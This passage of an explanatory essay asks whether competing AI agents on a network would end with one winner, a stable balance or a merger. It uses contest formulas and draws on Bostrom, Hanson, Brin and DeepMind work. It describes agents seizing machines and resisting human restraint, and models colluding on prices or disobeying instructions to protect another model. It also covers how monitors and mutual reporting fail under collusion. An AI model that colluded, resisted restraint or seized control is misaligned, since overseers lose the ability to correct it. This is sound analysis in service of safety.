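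Anderson does not think making agents more cooperative is enough, because agents that defer too easily to a group may join it in doing harm. He would like them to resist bad influences without pursuing their own tasks regardless of the consequences. Training for both may be hard, since the stubbornness that protects an agent from manipulation could also stop it from giving way in a dispute.

Mythos 5's high truce rate is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial situation and from the company that makes the model. Mythos 5 is also somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test, and it might behave better when it does. In other tests, Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness inside the model and saw no dramatic change in behaviour. That makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the truces in the turf war, but does not rule it out.

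The bigger difficulty is that the three instructions looked like a mistake, so once the agents understood the situation, they could reasonably suppose that a human would want to know and could decide which language to use. But agents working for two competing companies might understand each other and still have no human whose decision both would accept.

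## Whether rivals would last or one would win

Agents from different companies that accept no common referee could fight, bargain or avoid each other for years. One side might win by taking nearly all the machines or becoming able to stop anyone from challenging it. Several sides might survive in a lasting balance if none can remove the others. The rivals might also merge by combining their goals or handing control to a system they build together.

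A victory and a merger can both produce a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. These powers could belong to a world dictator, an elected world government, a superintelligent machine, or a large population whose members had all come to share the same values. Bostrom also imagines a moral code whose followers favour one another. The more followers it has, the more an outsider loses by staying out, so eventually everyone might join.

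A singleton can contain an enormous number of agents with different goals, as a democratic country does. A network of a million conflicting programs would be a singleton if something on it could settle every important dispute and enforce the result. Even two agents would not form a singleton if neither could overrule the other.

### How a small lead can grow

Suppose agents A and B hold 60 and 40 per cent of a network's machines and use them to compete for control of the whole network. A simple formula for A's share after one round is

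A's next share = Aᵐ ÷ (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

where A and B are the present shares and m measures how strongly the contest favours the larger side. If m is 2, A's next share is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent.

| m | A's share at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

When m is above 1, any lead grows until one side has nearly everything. A narrow lead or a lower m only delays this. With an m of 2, a lead of 51 to 49 becomes 99 to 1 in seven rounds. With an m of 1.1, the leading side takes 22 rounds to go from 60 to 96 per cent.

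If there are more than two rivals, m also affects whether they have a reason to merge. Suppose A has 40 per cent, B and C have 30 per cent each, and m is 2. If B and C stay separate, A has 47 per cent after one round and 61 per cent after two. If they combine, they start with 60 per cent and A loses. So a contest that strongly favours the larger side gives weaker rivals a reason to unite, provided they can trust each other.

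The formula adapts one that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed for contests in which people spend money to win a prize, replacing each person's chance of winning with each rival's share of the machines. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Hirshleifer (1995) studied when people who can seize and defend resources, with no authority above them, will stay in balance. He concluded that the balance lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low m) and everyone earns enough to survive. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. With an m of 0.5, ten rivals would move towards 10 per cent each, but if each needed 15 per cent to keep running, at most six could last.

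Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides' resources, so 60 machines against 40 is the same contest as 60,000 against 40,000. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that the formula could use the difference instead, which gives even a side with no resources a small chance of winning. That version may describe hacking better, since an agent with very few machines might find a flaw that lets it into a much larger rival.

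*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) applies the difference version to whole societies and lets competitors choose how much to invest in power. Closely matched rivals keep investing because each can gain a lot from a small improvement, so they tend to stay level. Those that fall far behind invest less because catching up is hardly worth the effort. In the model, equality always becomes unstable once a society is large enough, and power ends up with a few competitors or with one. This suggests that a network of thousands of rivals might shrink to a handful that stay closely matched. But the model is about people and families, and it assumes that building power faster takes disproportionately more resources, which may not hold for programs that can copy themselves easily.

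### What makes a contest decisive

Returns to scale help determine m. In the formula, doubling an agent's machines multiplies its strength by 2ᵐ, which is 4 if m is 2 but only about 1.4 if m is 0.5. Wei Dai's loyal copies, which avoid most of the costs of managing people, would push m up. But m would fall if the largest agent had already taken the most useful machines and each new one added less.

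The balance between attack and defence also matters, but it could favour either a single winner or lasting rivalry. If a large agent can find and exploit weaknesses in everyone's software before anyone else finds them, its lead will grow quickly. But no lead is safe if a small agent needs only one weakness to ruin a large one. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That was more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which can find such flaws by itself. Defenders had a head start in that case because Anthropic's partners had used the model to find and fix flaws before its public release, but an agent that kept its discoveries secret could give attackers the head start.

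Advances can also leak to competitors, who may copy a program, hire the people who built it, or train their own model on its answers. Suppose m is 2, but after every round B copies part of what gave A its advantage. When A's share rises to 69 per cent, 19 points above an even split, a leak that removes 40 per cent of that lead takes away nearly 8 points and leaves A with about 62 per cent.

| Part of A's advantage that leaks each round | Where A's share eventually settles |
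|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 50% or more | 50% |

If a moderate part of the stronger rival's advantage leaks to the weaker one, the two can remain unequal but in a stable balance, even in a contest that one would otherwise win. A tax that transferred the same part of the advantage would have the same effect.

Whether B can catch up also depends on how long a round takes. Suppose B needs four months to copy an advance. If a round takes a year, B can catch up before A has gained much. If a round takes a week, A goes from 60 to 96 per cent in three weeks, and B copies the advance far too late.

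### The case for a single winner

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. This could happen if somebody got far ahead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), then used that lead to stop others from catching up. The leader would need a decisive advantage only briefly, because it could then prevent leaks itself. Once formed, a singleton might last forever if it could detect and suppress every internal challenge.

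As further evidence, Bostrom points out that bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and that countries have since formed regional alliances and international institutions. But empires have also broken up, and the number of United Nations member states has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193. The singleton hypothesis sets no deadline, so even centuries of rivalry would not refute it. Bostrom acknowledges that although better surveillance would help a central authority, wider use of cryptography could make central control harder.

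The writer Tim Tyler is more confident. He observes that evolution has often built cooperative structures, and that people can already organise things on a planetary scale, as the global computer network shows. He considers a future in which all living things belong to one intelligent organism. But in *The Second Superintelligence*, Tyler expects machines to bring about this unity mainly by shutting out competitors. He thinks the first superintelligence would spread everywhere before it faced much competition, and would try to stop others with different goals from becoming established because they might later get in its way.

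Tyler gives reasons to expect both a high m and little leakage. Information technology often produces one dominant company because customers find it hard to switch. The most valuable programs run on private servers, where competitors cannot easily copy them. Competition law currently limits how large companies can become, but regulators have never faced a superintelligent opponent.

Tyler calls the appearance of two superintelligences at about the same time "unlikely, but rather worrying". In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, two such machines join forces, but Tyler thinks they would more likely have incompatible goals and try to eclipse each other. He would prefer an easy victory for one side, because fewer people might die. If academics or an open-source project released the technology to everyone, he thinks many superintelligences might compete for a long time before one pulled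 ahead.

His argument depends heavily on one organisation being well ahead before superintelligence arrives. He also says little about why a long contest must end with one winner. Leaks or diminishing returns could keep several rivals going. He wrongly expected the first trillionaire before 2016, so he may also overestimate how quickly technology concentrates power.

### The case for many

In a 2008 debate, Robin Hanson disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thought a single system might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought intelligence depends on very many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so one project was unlikely to discover most of them alone. He expected many systems to trade with one another, copy one another's improvements and grow together, as the parts of an economy do. Farming and industry also greatly increased growth,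 and their pioneers gained a lot, but other people adopted the new methods too.

Hanson's view implies a substantial leak, so it fits the lower rows of the table. It is a prediction rather than a recommendation. Bostrom cites Hanson's own model of space colonisation, in which competing colonists who are not part of a singleton burn up the resources they are racing to reach.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent could take a request for a financial report and ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. The first agent would then combine the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

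The argument for expecting many agents is mainly economic. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents, and shared communication standards make it easier for those agents to find and use one another's skills.

Tomašev and colleagues also argued that no single model had all the skills that general intelligence requires, noting that most models could not complete software tasks that take people more than about three hours. This argument is weaker now, because in May 2026 METR estimated that limit at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The argument from cost still applies, because even a model that can do everything may not be the cheapest way to do a simple job.

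However, specialised agents do not have to be rivals. The four agents writing the report are more like a company than a set of competitors, and a large enough network of this kind might count as one agent by List and Pettit's standard. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that one group of agents could quickly outcompete the rest and then use its resources to resist people's attempts to restrain it. They think people may have to act to preserve plurality, so they recommend limiting how much power and computing any agent, group or owner can accumulate.

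*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that diverse teams of AI agents are more likely than a single superintelligent agent to make major discoveries, because they try more approaches and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. The paper gives the example of stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid after an influential 1954 study appeared to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. Some members of a diverse team can also take risks on unlikely ideas while others check the results carefully.

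Their argument is about agents that work together to make discoveries, so it does not show that independent rivals would survive a contest. One owner could run the whole team, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity if that helped it achieve its goals. But a leader that replaced all its agents with identical copies might make fewer discoveries per machine, which would lower m and give its rivals a better chance.

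### Rivals that watch one another

The science fiction writer David Brin thinks people should keep AIs separate. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) complains that almost everyone imagines AI as a corporation's slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He thinks all three lead to disaster. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an article for *Wired*, he proposes making AIs compete and report one another's misconduct, because he expects that soon only an AI will be quick enough to catch another AI cheating.

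For AIs to hold one another accountable, each would need a separate identity, with a registered name and a real-world address. Otherwise, an AI that others accused of cheating could disappear and return under another name. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin calls the principle reciprocal accountability and wants many types of mind to compete fairly. People already use this principle when they rely on rival companies, lawyers and newspapers to expose one another.

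However, the AIs may collude. If two of them can split the proceeds of a fraud, each may gain more by staying silent than by reporting the other. Anthropic's pricing agents easily kept their prices aligned, and the Berkeley researchers found that models would disobey instructions in order to protect another model.

More watchers help only if they decide independently. Suppose ten AIs know about a fraud and each has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If they are copies that all decide the same way, the chance is still 90 per cent. Registering ten AIs separately would make little difference if they all ran the same model, so Brin's call for different types of mind matters as much as his call for separate identities.

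Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards that could make collusion less attractive. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would have to deposit something valuable, which it would lose if an independent overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. Monitors would look for suspicious patterns, such as supposedly independent agents fixing prices or passing money around in a circle. But these patterns may be hard to interpret when programs keep prices high without communicating.

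*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a group of agents can fail because of how it is organised, even if every agent is aligned (roughly, does what people want). The agents might settle too early on the same wrong answer, or reuse one another's work until an error spreads through the whole group. Brin's watchers could miss these failures because no individual is cheating.

If central institutions are used to protect a balance, somebody has to keep the register of names, hold the deposits and enforce the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture these institutions and turn them against everyone else. The strongest agent could ignore institutions that were too weak, but institutions that could overrule every agent and defeat every challenger would have the powers of a singleton, even with thousands of competitors beneath them.

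### The race among today's models

Recent competition among AI companies gives some evidence about how long a lead can last. OpenAI's GPT-4 led an Epoch AI index, which combines results from more than 50 tests, for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between the end of that lead and June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Among these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

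The lead among companies changed less often than these figures suggest, since a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, lost first place to its own successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, after seven weeks. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a new lead, even one too small to be statistically significant. In its data to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, which is practically a tie. On a different index in early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

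Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an idea of how quickly advances spread. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six on a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 had found a lag of three months, so the gap may have widened slightly.

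The true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on improving public scores. Companies also do not always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applies to Epoch AI's estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months than four.

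These figures count against Tyler's assumption that one organisation will be far ahead when superintelligence arrives, at least if companies' private models are similarly close. But a lead among products is weak evidence about what autonomous rivals would do, partly because test scores don't measure control over machines. Thousands of agents with opposing owners can run on the same model, so there could be many rivals even if one company's model had a monopoly. Agents built on different companies' models could also all work for the same owner.

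AI companies also compete under conditions that help their rivals catch up. They sell access to their models, their employees change jobs, and the law forbids them from destroying each other's data centres. An agent trying to control a network might never publish or sell an improvement, and might attack any rival that began to catch up. A contest between such agents could move much faster than companies release new products. A four-month lag between rivals would keep the leader from taking control only if it needed more than four months to turn its advantage into control.

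### What each outcome would mean for people

If a single agent won, no fight between rivals would interrupt the network that a hospital uses to store its records and schedule its operations. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could prevent arms races and extreme inequality. It might hardly be noticeable in daily life if it only guaranteed security and a few other basic conditions. But if the winner cared little about patients, the hospital would have no other network to move to. Today people can leave a badly run country, and its neighbours can overtake it or set a better example, but a bad singleton would remove these protections.

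With several lasting rivals, the hospital could change suppliers, and each supplier would have a reason to treat it well. But the hospital could lose service during a fight it had nothing to do with. Competition might also favour careless suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that thorough safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose one that skips them. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more. They also propose automatic controls that would slow or halt trading if, for instance, one group of agents suddenly began to take over the available resources. Such a halt might protect the network, but the hospital would need a guarantee that its own work could continue.

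A merger would spare the hospital the fighting but might leave it with no say in the terms. Two agents may prefer a wide range of deals to a fight, and some of those deals could reassign the hospital's machines to other work. Patients would be safer if one of the agents had been pursuing patients' interests and had insisted that the merged agent keep that goal. If neither had, the hospital would depend on the merged agent as much as on one that had won outright.
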